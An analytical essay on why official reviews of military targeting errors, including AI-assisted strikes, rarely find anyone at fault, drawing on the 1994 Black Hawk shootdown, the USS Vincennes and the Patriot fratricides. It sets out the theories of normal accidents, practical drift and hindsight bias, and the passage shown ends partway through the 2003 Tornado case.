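# Why reviews of human-machine targeting errors rarely assign fault

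## What a targeting review does, and what assigning fault means

A targeting review is an official inquiry into a military attack that hit, or may have hit, the wrong people or the wrong place. The dead may be civilians or soldiers on the attacker's own side, which the military calls fratricide. Armed forces run these reviews to find out what happened, prevent it from happening again, and decide whether anyone should be held responsible. Most concern small events that few outsiders hear about. *In Search of Answers* (Mahanty, 2020) puts the number that the US military had carried out since 2001 in the thousands. Mahanty's organisation, the Center for Civilians in Conflict, read more than 220 of the files together with Columbia Law School. Officers told the researchers that the word "investigation" alone can make soldiers stop talking, so the aim of learning what happened conflicts with the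 aim of punishing those at fault.

Software now helps choose targets, so people can blame an error on something that cannot be court-martialed. The Intercept's *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (2026) reports that a strike on an elementary school in Minab, Iran, on 28 February 2026 killed more than 150 people, most of them children. Members of Congress were still asking the Pentagon for its findings in July, according to Stewart and Ali's *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (2026).

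### The targeting chain

The targeting chain is the sequence of people, databases and machines involved in identifying a possible target, striking it and assessing the result. In a student guide, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff divide the work into six phases, from the commander's objectives to an assessment. A slightly different division into seven steps is more useful for tracing an error.

1. Intelligence entry. Someone records that a building, a vehicle or a person may be a military target. The report may come from an informant, an intercepted call or a satellite image, and it goes into a database with a place and a date. It can be right on that date and wrong a year later.
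2. Nomination. Analysts build a file on the target and put it forward. Training slides from ISMLLW (2018), the International Society for Military Law and the Law of War, show how this works in a joint force: each component submits its own nominations, a coordination board merges them into one prioritised list, and planners draw the air missions from that list.
3. Vetting. Other analysts check whether the intelligence is accurate. The target development standards of the Joint Chiefs of Staff pair this with validation, which asks whether an attack would be lawful, useful and within the rules of engagement (the orders on when and how a force may fire). Staff also compare the target with a no-strike list of protected places such as schools and hospitals, which the doctrine of the Joint Chiefs of Staff (2018) keeps distinct from the target lists.
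4. Collateral damage estimate. Staff work out what else the weapon might destroy. In the ISMLLW slides the radius of concern shrinks from 500 metres at level one to 20 metres at level four, and level five is an estimate of casualties. A sample sheet for a headquarters carries the figures "D:250, N:12", evidently the expected casualties by day and by night, and an instruction to attack only at night.
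5. Approval. A commander decides, usually with a lawyer's advice. In the campaign against Islamic State in Iraq and Syria, a strike likely to kill more civilians than a set number had to go to a higher authority. The Pentagon dropped that threshold from its doctrine in 2018, according to the trade paper Defense Daily.
6. Strike. A crew finds the target, confirms that it is the right one and fires. Against a target that has only just appeared, staff may have to squeeze all the earlier checks into minutes.
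7. Damage assessment. Staff study video and imagery to see whether the weapon worked, and report any sign of civilian harm. Aerial images are poor at showing bodies under rubble, as Mahanty points out.

A fact can also get lost between steps. Larry Lewis, an analyst quoted in Defense Daily, found a set of drone strikes in which an operator or analyst knew that civilians were present, but the commander who decided to fire never heard about it. Asking which single person made the mistake doesn't help much in such cases.

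Software now acts at several of these points, mostly as decision-support systems, which gather data or recommend targets while a person formally approves the strike. The main American one is Palantir's Maven Smart System. Maven recommended the Minab school as a target, according to a Bloomberg report relayed in EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), which would place the software at the nomination stage. David Petraeus, a retired general, believes a person made the final decision, but the Pentagon had still not published its inquiry in late October.

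The Intercept describes a prototype AI assistant that analyses the civilian surroundings of an operation, a task close to the collateral damage estimate. In an Army exercise it cut the time needed to produce civilian assessments by 97 per cent, but that figure does not measure their accuracy. Since Minab, US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, has expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence at the vetting step, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). Automation goes furthest in air defence, where a machine may classify an incoming aircraft within seconds and leave the crew only a moment to stop the weapon from firing.

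### The kinds of review

Five kinds of review can follow a strike. This section describes the American versions. The rules for casualty assessments come from the Department of Defense's *Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response* (2023), and those for command investigations come from the Department of the Army's *Procedures for Administrative Investigations and Boards of Officers* (2016). US forces use the Army procedure more than any other to investigate civilian deaths.

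| Review | Who convenes it | Standard of proof | What it may conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Casualty assessment | The regional commander or a delegate | More likely than not | Whether the strike harmed civilians, how many, and how |
| Command investigation | A commander | Greater weight of the evidence | Facts, causes, individual failings, recommendations |
| Safety investigation | A commander or the service's safety office | No legal standard; expert judgement | Causes and remedies |
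| Criminal investigation | Military detectives, on credible information of a crime | Beyond reasonable doubt, at trial | Evidence for charges; only a court convicts |
| Independent or international inquiry | A government, a parliament or a UN body | Varies; often "reasonable grounds to believe" | Breaches of law, including by a state; no power to punish |

The casualty assessment, which older documents call a credibility assessment, is the quickest. No one who took part in the strike may write it, and the assessors do not need imagery to conclude that civilians probably died. Under the Department of Defense instruction, that conclusion does not in itself indicate a breach of the law of war, a crime or any other misconduct. In public, commands must speak of "information" and "results" rather than "evidence" and "findings", wording that avoids suggesting blame. If credible information of a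 crime turns up, the assessors must stop, preserve what they have and call in criminal investigators. Otherwise, the assessment can end once the commander approves it, without anyone having asked whether a person failed in a duty.

The assessment has displaced the fuller inquiry. Mahanty dates the change to 2014, when the air campaign in Iraq and Syria was producing more reports than commanders had officers to investigate. The new procedure made reports less likely to go unexamined, but it also made it harder to draw lessons from any one strike.

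A command investigation can go much deeper. The official who orders it, called the convening authority, also sets its scope. (The Army splits this role into an "appointing" and an "approval" authority, but generally one person is both.) The investigating officer normally has to be senior to anyone whose conduct is in question. The convening authority may then approve, reject, change or add to the findings, so long as the evidence supports the result. The convening authority may also use that evidence to discipline a soldier, after giving the soldier at least ten days to reply.

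Two rules in the Department of the Army regulation affect who gets blamed. An official whose policies or decisions the inquiry will examine may have a conflict of interest, and should pass the matter to the next superior. Generally, only five of the Army's most senior officials may order an inquiry into alleged misconduct by a general. An ordinary command investigation can therefore examine people lower in the chain of command more easily than those higher up.

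The Army rewrote parts of this procedure in June 2025, on the orders of the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth. Officials must now judge whether a complaint rests on enough credible information before any fact-finding begins, according to Army Times (2025). Hegseth defined credible evidence as "attributable or corroborated information", as quoted by Task & Purpose. The change seems to have been aimed mainly at complaints about matters such as toxic leadership, and it is unclear how far the new requirement affects inquiries into strikes. Hegseth's September 2025 order calling for command-directed investigations to close within 30 days (ABC News, 2025) could matter more. Mahanty describes one careful inquiry, into the death of a single Afghan farmer, that took 40 days.

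Much of what witnesses tell safety investigators is privileged, and the investigators may not give it to a legal inquiry into the same accident. Criminal investigations have the highest bar, because war crimes generally require intent or something close to it, which an honest mistake lacks. International inquiries have the widest scope. EconoTimes reports that a UN mission counted 157 dead at Minab and found grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. But these inquiries also have the least access to evidence, since they cannot open a classified target file or order an American officer to testify.

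Inspectors general examine systems rather than individual strikes. In May 2026 the DoD Office of Inspector General published an evaluation of the Pentagon's plan for reducing civilian harm (2026), and in the same week it announced another evaluation, of how US Southern Command selects targets (2026). The published evaluation found that officials had been shutting down parts of the plan, according to Stars and Stripes (2026). An analysis in Just Security concludes from that evaluation that the Pentagon is breaching its own policy and federal law.

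The written rules describe much more reviewing than now takes place. The Intercept reports that the Pentagon's civilian protection centre went from 40 staff to nine during 2025, and that Central Command's team shrank from ten people to one. The Pentagon also abandoned a database meant to hold the results of every review. In May 2026 the head of Central Command knew of one active civilian casualty investigation, in a campaign that had used 13,629 munitions. *Top Commanders Told Hegseth Not to Cut Civilian Protection Program, Poll Showed* (Rose and Allam, 2026) reports that Hegseth made the cuts against the advice of top commanders, and that by August the department was considering a partial reversal.

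Official counts of civilian deaths look low beside those of outsiders. The Pentagon acknowledged 153 civilian deaths for all of 2025, excluding those from strikes on boats in the Caribbean and the Pacific, according to CBS News' *U.S. military operations killed 153 civilians last year, Pentagon says* (2026). The monitoring group Airwars had gathered reports of at least 224 from that spring's campaign in Yemen alone. Some of those reports may be wrong, but a death that no assessment confirms is unlikely to lead to a finding of fault.

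Even a full investigation depends on what people report and whom the investigator asks. In a 2013 survey that Mahanty cites, 55 per cent of soldiers and 40 per cent of marines said they would report a member of their unit for injuring or killing a civilian. Investigators interviewed civilians in only one in five cases in the study. In the other cases, American troops were often close enough to have conducted interviews.

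### Five meanings of "fault"

People who argue over whether a review "found anyone at fault" are often using the word in different senses.

Causal contribution is the weakest sense of fault. It means that the strike would not have happened, or would have done less harm, if this person or machine had acted differently. An administrative failing is a breach of a duty that comes with a job, such as skipping a required check, and someone can lose a promotion or a command over it. Criminal guilt means that a court has found that someone committed an offence with the required state of mind. A state is responsible under international law when its forces' conduct on duty breaches one of its obligations, whether or not any individual is guilty. Moral blame is the judgement that someone ought to have acted otherwise because they had enough knowledge and control to do so. No military review is tasked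 with deciding moral blame, though it may be what the victims' families most want to know.

Fault in the strict sense is a finding that an identified person or office failed in a duty. Causal contribution falls short of it.

A hypothetical strike shows how much the senses of fault can differ. An air force holds a file on a warehouse where an armed group keeps rockets. Its rules require someone to recheck such a file within the 90 days before a strike. Sixty days before the strike, an analyst checks the warehouse, sees lorries at the loading doors and marks it as active. But the group has already left, and the lorries belong to a flour merchant. A program then ranks the warehouse near the top of the week's target list, largely because of the lorries. A lawyer and a commander read the file, see a low casualty estimate and approve a night attack. The attack kills six workers asleep inside.

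The review establishes causal contribution by finding that the analyst misread the lorries, that the program carried the mistake forward, and that the commander approved the strike because of both. It finds no administrative failing, since everyone followed the rules and the lorries would have misled most analysts. It finds no crime, because nobody knew or suspected that civilians were there. Its terms of reference don't cover whether the state broke international law or whether anyone is morally to blame, and it is hard to say what the analyst, the lawyer or the commander should have done differently with what they had.

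All of that could be correct, but somebody still decided that a 60-day-old observation was recent enough to justify a lethal strike, and somebody bought a program that counted lorries as evidence of rockets. The Army's regulation tells investigators to examine policies, training and leadership where relevant. Whether they examine the role of the person who wrote the 90-day rule depends on the scope of the inquiry, which is set by a convening authority who may have written the rule or may work for the person who did. The conflict-of-interest rule is meant for this situation, but somebody has to notice that it applies.

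Whether a review describes a cause or a failing can also depend on who writes it. In June 2008 a US company commander in eastern Afghanistan saw two men digging beside a road and took them for bombers. The men did not react to warning shots, and two minutes later the commander ordered the squad to fire. The squad killed Naiz Mohamed, a farmer who was repairing an irrigation ditch with his son. The investigating officer described a cause, writing that US forces "misinterpreted" what the men were doing. The task force commander who reviewed the file came close to finding a failing, writing that the company commander "should have continued to maneuver his forces" until sure of the target, and called the death unnecessary. Nobody suspected a crime, and Mahanty mentions no punishment.

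### The claim to be tested

Reviews of targeting errors often name a human error as a cause, sometimes lead to discipline, and very rarely lead to a conviction. This claim is more exact than the common complaint that nobody is ever held responsible, which is too broad to test. It covers only mistakes, so the prosecution of Staff Sergeant Robert Bales, who murdered Afghan civilians in 2012, is not a counterexample.

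A claim that reviews "seldom" assign fault should be supported by a rate, but Mahanty's study gives none for either discipline or conviction. The evidence is therefore a set of well-documented cases, most of them notorious. These cases probably overstate how often people are punished, because an army has more reason to punish someone when it is under public pressure. If findings of fault are rare even in these cases, they are unlikely to be common in the rest. They could be rare because the people involved did nothing that deserved a finding of fault, or because the reviews never had the scope to make one.

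## The 1994 Black Hawk shootdown and the theories of normal accidents and drift

On 14 April 1994 two US Air Force F-15 fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people on board. The weather was clear, nobody was firing at the fighters, and the crew of a radar aircraft had spoken to both the fighters and the helicopters that morning. Unlike most casualty assessments, the inquiry that followed had the people and evidence needed to ask who had failed. An accident board collected testimony from 137 witnesses, the Air Force examined 14 officers for possible offences, and Congress asked its audit office, GAO (now the Government Accountability Office), to check the process. GAO's report, *Operation Provide Comfort* (1997), is the main public account. Organisational theorists have studied the case because many people made mistakes that morning and no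 single mistake seems enough to explain the deaths.

### How the identification failed

Since 1991 the United States and its allies had banned Iraqi aircraft from flying north of the 36th parallel, to protect Kurdish refugees. Controllers aboard an AWACS (Airborne Warning and Control System) aircraft directed the traffic, and each day a pair of fighters swept the zone before other aircraft entered. Army helicopters flew so often to Zakhu, a town near the Turkish border, that they were exempt from waiting for the sweep. Leveson, Allen and Storey report in *The Analysis of a Friendly Fire Accident using a Systems Model of Accidents* that nobody had told the fighter pilots about this exemption.

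On 14 April the helicopters were flying well beyond Zakhu to take a new commander to meet Kurdish and UN representatives in Irbil and another town, according to Eflein's legal analysis, *A Case Study of Rules of Engagement in Joint Operations*. The day's flight schedule gave no specific times for them, only "as required". The helicopter pilots radioed the AWACS on leaving Zakhu, but the controller who took the call did not recognise the code name for Irbil, did not look it up, and assumed they would stay near the border. When the helicopters flew in among mountains, the symbol that marked them as helicopters dropped off the AWACS screens.

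About two minutes after entering the zone, the lead F-15 pilot, Captain Eric Wickson, detected something flying low and slow on radar. A fighter can send a radio query to an unknown aircraft, whose transponder should return a coded reply. Wickson's first type of query got no valid reply. The Black Hawks' transponders were set to the code for Turkey, and other Black Hawk pilots later told GAO that they routinely kept that code because nobody had said it was wrong. Wickson's other type of query, which was encrypted, showed a friendly reply for about a second and then nothing, for reasons no investigator has established.

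Wickson reported the contact to the AWACS twice. The first time, a controller answered that there was nothing on radar there. The second time, the controller confirmed a radar return but did not mention that it might be friendly. Yet the AWACS consoles were receiving friendly codes from the helicopters during those minutes, intermittently at first and then continuously for two minutes.

The pilots then flew past to look. Wickson looked for three or four seconds, and his wingman, Lieutenant Colonel Randy May, for two or three. Wickson mistook the Black Hawks for Hinds, a Russian-made type that Iraq flew, partly because the extra fuel tanks on their stub wings resembled the Hind's weapons. He later admitted that they could have been Syrian or Iranian Hinds. Asked to confirm, May answered "Tally two". Wickson took this as confirmation, but May later testified that he had meant only that there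 were two helicopters. Each pilot fired one missile.

The Airborne Command Element, a major or lieutenant colonel aboard the AWACS, could also have stopped the attack. This officer acted for the operation's director of air operations, and standing orders required pilots to report any unidentified aircraft to the officer, but Wickson and May spoke only to the controllers. The officer overheard the intercept but did not intervene, and later testified that the pilots had not seemed committed to an attack and that their speed was a surprise.

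### What the board found and what it left out

The task force commander ordered a safety investigation and gave it to the former commander of the task force's own air component. Later that day, the defence secretary, William Perry, replaced it with an accident investigation because its results would be more open to the public. The new board reported after 42 days.

Its president described a chain of events that began at the top. The task force had not given its units clear guidance, so helicopter and fighter operations ran separately. Training had left some crews with a simplified version of the rules of engagement (ROE). The AWACS mission commander had flown once in three months and was not currently qualified. Finally, Wickson misidentified the helicopters, and May did not say that he had not identified anything. But the president also wrote, in an opinion that GAO reprints, that Wickson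 was "acting within the specified ROE". Eflein infers that, if this is true, the rules themselves may have been seriously deficient. In that case, the people who wrote and approved them bear some responsibility.

GAO found three defects in the board's account. The board did not mention the pilots' duty to contact the Airborne Command Element. It repeated a former commander's claim that this officer had no authority to make decisions, although witnesses in a better position to know had testified otherwise. Its president also blamed the lack of a reply to the F-15s' first query on the helicopters' wrong code, but a later Air Force analysis showed that, with the settings the pilots said they had used, the F-15s should have displayed a reply whatever the code. All three defects made the survivors' conduct look better, and the third put part of the blame on the helicopter crews, who had died.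 GAO found no sign that anyone had pressured the board.

The board's legal adviser explained the first omission by saying that the officer had known about the intercept anyway, so the missing report was not a significant cause, and that contacting the officer "may not have been common practice". The board did not know that a week earlier, F-15 pilots had ignored the Airborne Command Element's repeated orders to break off an intercept. The director of air operations had responded by telling the F-15 squadron's representative that this officer's word was final. GAO thought a fuller board report could have affected later discipline but would not have changed the board's conclusion about the causes.

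### Fourteen officers and one trial

Perry called the shootdown "a tragedy that never should have happened" and approved the removal of a general and another officer from their duties, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Report Blames Human Error in Copter Tragedy* (1994). Two Air Force commands then considered criminal charges, one command for the AWACS personnel and the other for the pilots and the task force staff.

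Investigators in the AWACS inquiry took new testimony, flew on an AWACS and watched simulated missions. The pilots' own wing commander ran the other inquiry, which heard no witnesses and relied on the board's interviews. That inquiry listed involuntary manslaughter as a possible offence by both pilots, but led to charges against only the wingman, May. The other pilot, Wickson, who had made the identification and fired first, testified at May's hearing under a grant of immunity.

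| Officer | Result of the 1994 inquiries | Added in August 1995 |
|---|---|---|
| F-15 lead pilot | No charge; letter of reprimand | Negative evaluation; three years off flying |
| F-15 wingman | Charges of negligent homicide and dereliction of duty, but no trial; letter of reprimand | Negative evaluation; three years off flying |
| AWACS senior director | Court-martial for dereliction of duty; acquittal | Negative evaluation; at least three years off controlling aircraft |
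| Two AWACS controllers | Charges of dereliction, but no trial; letters of reprimand | Negative evaluation; at least three years off controlling aircraft |
| AWACS mission commander and Airborne Command Element | Charges of dereliction, but no trial; letters of reprimand | None |
| Task force commander, a brigadier general | Letter of admonition; move to a post without command | Negative evaluation |

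Only one officer stood trial, the AWACS senior director, Captain Jim Wang, and a court-martial acquitted him in June 1995. In several of the other decisions, someone else's conduct reduced the officer's responsibility. The AWACS inquiry advised against homicide charges because the pilots' mistake was an "independent, unforeseeable, intervening act". The military judge who examined the case against May advised dropping it because Wickson had probably announced the attack before May answered, which would have relieved May of the duty to identify the helicopters independently. An Army lawyer cleared the task force's chief of staff partly because that officer had relied on experienced colonels. Each of these reasons may be sound, but when enough people are involved, almost all of them can cite someone else's conduct in this way.

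The last column of the table exists because of politics as much as law. In August 1995, six days after a congressional hearing at which victims' families spoke, the Air Force chief of staff found that several officers' performance evaluations did not reflect their failures. He wrote seven letters of evaluation, including one for the brigadier general who commanded the air component. GAO took no position on whether the punishments fitted the conduct. It could not rule out improper influence on the charging decisions, because the Pentagon refused to let it interview the officers who made them.

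The case therefore counts against any claim that reviews never find fault, because ten officers received letters in the first round alone, and those letters meet the strict definition of fault. The narrower claim still holds, since the only trial ended in an acquittal.

### Complexity and coupling

Ten years earlier, the sociologist Charles Perrow had called accidents like this "normal accidents." His book *Normal Accidents* (1984), which grew out of a study of the Three Mile Island nuclear accident, classifies systems on two dimensions.

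One dimension is how the parts interact. In what Perrow calls a linear system, such as an assembly line, a breakdown affects the next step in an order that everyone can see. In an interactively complex system, parts affect each other in sequences that nobody planned and that operators cannot see or quickly understand, often because they have to rely on indirect readings. The other dimension is coupling, or how little slack there is between the parts. In a tightly coupled system, one event sets off the next quickly and in a fixed order, leaving little time to recover. A university is complex but loosely coupled, since a problem in one department can wait, while a dam is tightly coupled but fairly linear.

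Perrow argued that a system that is both complex and tightly coupled will eventually have an accident in which small failures combine in unforeseen ways. He called such an accident "normal" because it follows from the system's structure, even if it is rare. More safeguards may not help, because each one adds new interactions.

The shootdown fits the first dimension well. Leveson and colleagues found that all the equipment had worked as intended, except perhaps the identification system. The trouble lay in how the parts of the operation were connected. Army helicopters and Air Force fighters had separate chains of command that met only near the top. Because the helicopters lacked the fighters' anti-jamming radios, they stayed on a different frequency as a safety measure and could not hear the fighters discussing them.

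Tight coupling fits the shootdown much less well. The standing orders were meant to slow an encounter down so that headquarters could check. The helicopters were flying slowly and threatened nobody, and the officer directing the day's mission from the ground told GAO that the fighters had time to go back to Turkey, refuel, and still catch them inside the zone. Wickson did cite worries about ground fire, the terrain and a possible air threat. The task force commander suspected that the pilots hurried because two F-16s were due in 10 to 15 minutes and might have taken the kill. Patriot missile crews in 2003, by contrast, had to decide within seconds because the targets on their radar appeared to be moving so fast. The F-15 pilots largely set their own pace, so it is easier to blame them for haste than operators whose pace is set by a machine.

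### Practical drift

Scott Snook, an Army officer who had himself been a victim of friendly fire, studied the shootdown in his book *Friendly Fire* (2000). He thought Perrow's categories were too static, since units in northern Iraq had depended on each other very little for three years and then completely for a few minutes. He proposed practical drift as the explanation, which the book's publisher, Princeton University Press, describes as "the slow, steady uncoupling of practice from written procedure".

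Snook describes four stages that differ in how closely units depend on each other and in whether people follow written rules or do what the immediate task seems to require.

1. Designed. Planners expect units to depend closely on each other, so they write strict rules that cover the worst case.
2. Engineered. The operation begins and people follow the rules, but from day to day the units have little to do with each other, and the rules start to look wasteful.
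3. Applied. Each unit replaces the rules with habits that suit its own work. The move from the second stage to the third is the drift itself.
4. Failed. Events suddenly tie the units together again. Each acts on its own habits while expecting the others to follow the rulebook.

The AWACS crews' handling of helicopters is a good example of drift. The "enroute" controller was supposed to hand over any aircraft entering the no-fly zone to the controller responsible for the zone. Helicopters usually went only a few miles in, so crews stopped transferring them, which saved two handovers per flight and did no harm while the helicopters stayed near the border. On the day of the shootdown, the helicopters went further, and the zone controller did not know they were there.

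Other safeguards had weakened in similar ways. Experienced staff flew with each new AWACS crew to explain local practice, but on 14 April one of them was taking a break in the galley and the other was reading and napping. Nobody from the helicopter unit had attended the weekly scheduling meeting for three or four months.

Leveson and colleagues accept much of this but dispute some of Snook's details. Snook traces the missing handover partly to a broken computer terminal, which had separated two controllers who normally sat side by side. Leveson and colleagues reply that crews did not hand helicopters over even when the seating was normal. They are also more cautious about motives. The pilots faced possible charges of negligent homicide, and their explanations immediately after the shootdown differed significantly from those they gave a week later. The threat of punishment made it harder to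 learn what had happened. Officers described the same conflict between punishment and learning to Mahanty's researchers years later.

Sidney Dekker's *Drift into Failure* (2011) extends the idea from front-line crews to managers and regulators. One of its main cases is Alaska Airlines Flight 261, which crashed in January 2000 with 88 people on board after a screw in the tail wore out. Over about a decade, the airline had lengthened the interval between greasings of the screw from roughly 700 flight hours to about 2,550. Each extension was modest, had official approval, and seemed safe because the one before it had caused no trouble.

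Dekker lists five features of drift: scarcity and competition, small steps, sensitivity to how things were first set up, technology whose behaviour nobody fully knows, and a protective structure that contributes to the danger. Most of them were present in northern Iraq. Shrinking budgets and a growing number of operations had left AWACS crews overworked and undertrained. The radio frequency chosen for safety prevented the helicopters and fighters from communicating.

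Drift is easy to recognise after an accident, which is a weakness of the theory. Any large organisation departs from its written procedures in hundreds of ways, and most are harmless or even improvements. Neither Snook nor Dekker offers a reliable way to tell in advance which ones will lead to deaths.

### Hindsight and outcome bias

May told GAO's investigators that, looking back, the pilots should have flown past a second time, though he had been comfortable with the decision when he made it. Psychologists have measured how much knowing the outcome affects such hindsight judgments.

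In *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975), Baruch Fischhoff gave students a short account of a war in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal and asked how likely each of four endings had been. Students who did not know the ending put the chance of a British victory at about 34 per cent on average, compared with about 57 per cent among those who had read that the British won. Students who had read of a different ending rated that ending as more likely instead. The effect persisted when Fischhoff asked people to answer as if they did not know what had happened.

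Outcome bias is a related error, in which people judge the quality of a decision by its result. Baron and Hershey, in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (1988), described a doctor who recommends a heart operation that kills 8 per cent of patients. Students rated the doctor's thinking as better when the patient lived than when the patient died, though they had the same information about the decision in both cases. Those who were asked whether the outcome should count said it should not.

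Experts also judge the same care more harshly when the outcome is worse. Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991) had 112 anaesthetists review 21 real cases in which a patient had come to harm. Each case came in two versions that differed only in whether the injury was temporary or permanent. Changing a temporary injury to a permanent one lowered the share of reviewers who called the care appropriate by 31 percentage points, and the opposite change raised it by 28.

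Kamin and Rachlinski (1995) tested whether hindsight affects judgments of negligence. They asked one group whether a city should pay for a precaution against flooding, and 24 per cent said yes. A second group learned that the city had not paid and that a flood had followed, and 57 per cent called the city negligent. Warning this group about hindsight made no significant difference.

These results suggest that reviewers will tend to be too harsh on the people involved when a strike kills 26 people, and too lenient when nobody dies. A week before the shootdown, F-15 pilots who ignored orders to break off an intercept received a reminder through their squadron's representative. Their conduct was arguably more defiant than Wickson's, but it caused no crash. Since most targeting reviews begin only after reported harm, reckless decisions that turn out well rarely get any review.

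### How operators can get the blame and escape punishment

Perrow complained that investigators blamed operators for 60 to 80 per cent of accidents and tended to stop looking once they had. The usual complaint about reviews of military strikes is that no one is held accountable. Both complaints can be true, because Perrow was writing about causes and the other complaint is about fault.

The Air Force did what Perrow describes. Its special task force involved more than 120 people and 30,000 hours of work. The task force concluded that the shootdown did not point to a larger problem in the service and named two breakdowns in individual performance: the AWACS crew had not given an accurate picture, and the pilots had misidentified their target. Attributing an accident to individual error tends to end the examination of the organisation. If investigators then find that the individuals made an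 honest mistake under difficult conditions, the examination of the individuals can end too, with nobody found culpable.

A simpler explanation for some lenient results is that the investigators did not look very hard. GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (1995) examined a Gulf War incident in which American troops killed one US soldier and wounded another. An Army inquiry had cleared the officers involved without trying to resolve conflicting claims about warning shots and return fire.

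### Whether system explanations dissolve responsibility

An Air Combat Command official counted more than 130 separate mistakes behind the Black Hawk shootdown. Critics of system explanations object that, with so many causes, each person's share of the blame becomes too small to punish. Philosophers worry about similar "responsibility gaps" with machines, but in the shootdown the people involved were enough to create one. Leveson and colleagues say their model is for understanding and preventing accidents and does not determine blame.

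The objection is persuasive in this case. Crews in the same operation had flown more than 50,000 hours under much the same confused arrangements without a major accident. The arrangements made the mistake more likely, but they did not force Wickson to attack after one look of three or four seconds, or May to fire at something he had not identified. A system explanation that leaves out those choices is incomplete.

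Defenders reply that responsibility in such cases shifts to the people who shape the system. Perrow made this point at the end of the book, writing that "the issue is not risk, but power". Someone decided to leave flight times off the schedule, and someone allowed the two services' radios to remain incompatible. Within a day of the shootdown, commanders began adding helicopter times to the schedule, fitting new radios and painting white stripes on rotor blades, none of which required new knowledge.

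The reply has its own problem, because senior people also work within systems. The task force commander regularly flew with an F-16 squadron and saw helicopter times in its briefings. He assumed that every squadron received them, but this squadron had them because its head had gone out of his way to get them. If confusion excuses a controller, it may also excuse a general, and there may be no clear point at which the excuse stops applying.

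A sensible place to stop tracing causes is where someone had a duty to act, the means to do so, and a warning before the accident. The warning matters most because hindsight cannot have coloured evidence that dates from before the accident. Several warnings preceded the shootdown. In October 1993, helicopter pilots complained that fighters kept locking their radar onto them and asked for radios that could reach the fighters, but they did not get the radios until after the shootdown.

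The task force commander had also asked the commander of the 17th Air Force several times for an experienced F-15 pilot, because nobody on the task force staff could properly supervise the F-15 detachment. He was told that no one could be spared. The commander of the 17th Air Force was later the convening authority who had to decide on charges against the pilots and the task force's senior officers, including the task force commander.

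## Automated air defence, from the USS Vincennes to the Patriot shootdowns

Unlike the F-15 pilots over Iraq, who saw the helicopters with their own eyes before they fired, air-defence crews usually see only what a computer displays. On 3 July 1988 the US Navy cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus flying from Bandar Abbas to Dubai, and killed all 290 people on board. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz at the time. It carried Aegis, a combat system that joins radar, computers and missiles. Its tapes of sensor data showed an aircraft climbing steadily in a civilian air corridor and transmitting a civilian transponder code, but members of the crew had reported an Iranian F-14 fighter descending towards the ship. The captain, Will Rogers, fired about seven minutes after the airliner took off.

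Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the investigation, concluded in his report (1988) that Aegis had worked as designed, and that stress and the expectation of an attack had probably led crew members to distort the data without realising it. He judged that Rogers had acted prudently on the information he had. The report put part of the responsibility on Iran, for letting an airliner fly over a sea battle, and recommended no disciplinary action against anyone in the Navy. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, William Crowe, and the defence secretary, Frank Carlucci, approved that outcome. Carlucci also dropped a proposed mild letter of censure for the officer who coordinated the ship's air defence. Rogers later received the Legion of Merit for his service as captain.

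### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for cases in which people blame a human operator who had little control over an automated system. The operator absorbs the blame and protects the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the driver. Elish's examples include the control-room staff at Three Mile Island and the pilots of Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009.

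The Vincennes case fits this pattern only in part. Fogarty cleared the machine and attributed the error to people, but he did not find them at fault in the sense used here, and nobody was punished. Rogers also had real control, because Aegis did not fire by itself. Even if Aegis worked as designed, the design may have been poor. The consoles showed altitude as a number, so a sailor had to compare readings over time to tell whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, and Fogarty recommended improvements to the display.

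Elish's idea should fit better where the machine fires unless somebody stops it.

### The Patriot's automatic mode

The Patriot is a US Army missile system that defends against aircraft and ballistic missiles. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017), an engineering psychologist who worked with the system for more than 35 years, describes its two operating modes. In semi-automatic mode, the system cannot fire until an operator authorises the shot. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator intervenes, and operators have few chances to influence what it does.

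The Patriot's engineers took the logic of its automatic mode from Safeguard, an anti-missile system of the early 1970s designed to stop a Soviet nuclear attack at the edge of space. Almost anything Safeguard detected there would have been a warhead. The Patriot works in lower airspace, which it shares with friendly aircraft. Early studies found its algorithms too "brittle" for that setting because they handled unusual or ambiguous situations unreliably, and the Army at first told crews not to use the automatic mode.

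The 1991 Gulf War changed that policy. Ballistic missiles arrive too fast for a person to work through each step of an engagement, so crews switched the system to automatic mode against Iraqi Scuds. Nothing went visibly wrong, although Hawley heard anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft. After the war, the Army was confident in the system, cut operator training, and put less experienced people in the crews. In 1992 Hawley wrote a paper that described the known hazards of automation in air defence and argued for caution, but he could not persuade the developers of the system and its training.

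### How a Tornado became an anti-radiation missile

Shortly before midnight on 22 March 2003, in the first days of the invasion of Iraq, two Royal Air Force (RAF) Tornados were returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. A Patriot battery protecting troops nearby shot down the second, killing both crew members. *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention* (McCarthy, 2013) summarises the findings of the RAF board of inquiry.

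The Tornado was making a combat landing, staying high until it was close to the runway and then diving. The Patriot's software classifies radar tracks partly by flight path. A steep descent with no friendly transponder reply met its criteria for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar transmissions. These criteria were very broad because they had to cover anti-radiation missiles worldwide. The board thought the criteria should have matched the weapons known to be in the Iraqi theatre.

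A transponder reply would have prevented the error. Coalition aircraft used two kinds of reply, an encrypted one called Mode 4 and a simpler shared code called Mode 1. The battery's Mode 4 equipment worked, but it received no reply from the Tornado. The board deduced that the aircraft's transponder had failed, most likely because it lost power, and found that some power failures might give the crew no warning. The battery could not fall back on Mode 1 because nobody had loaded the codes.

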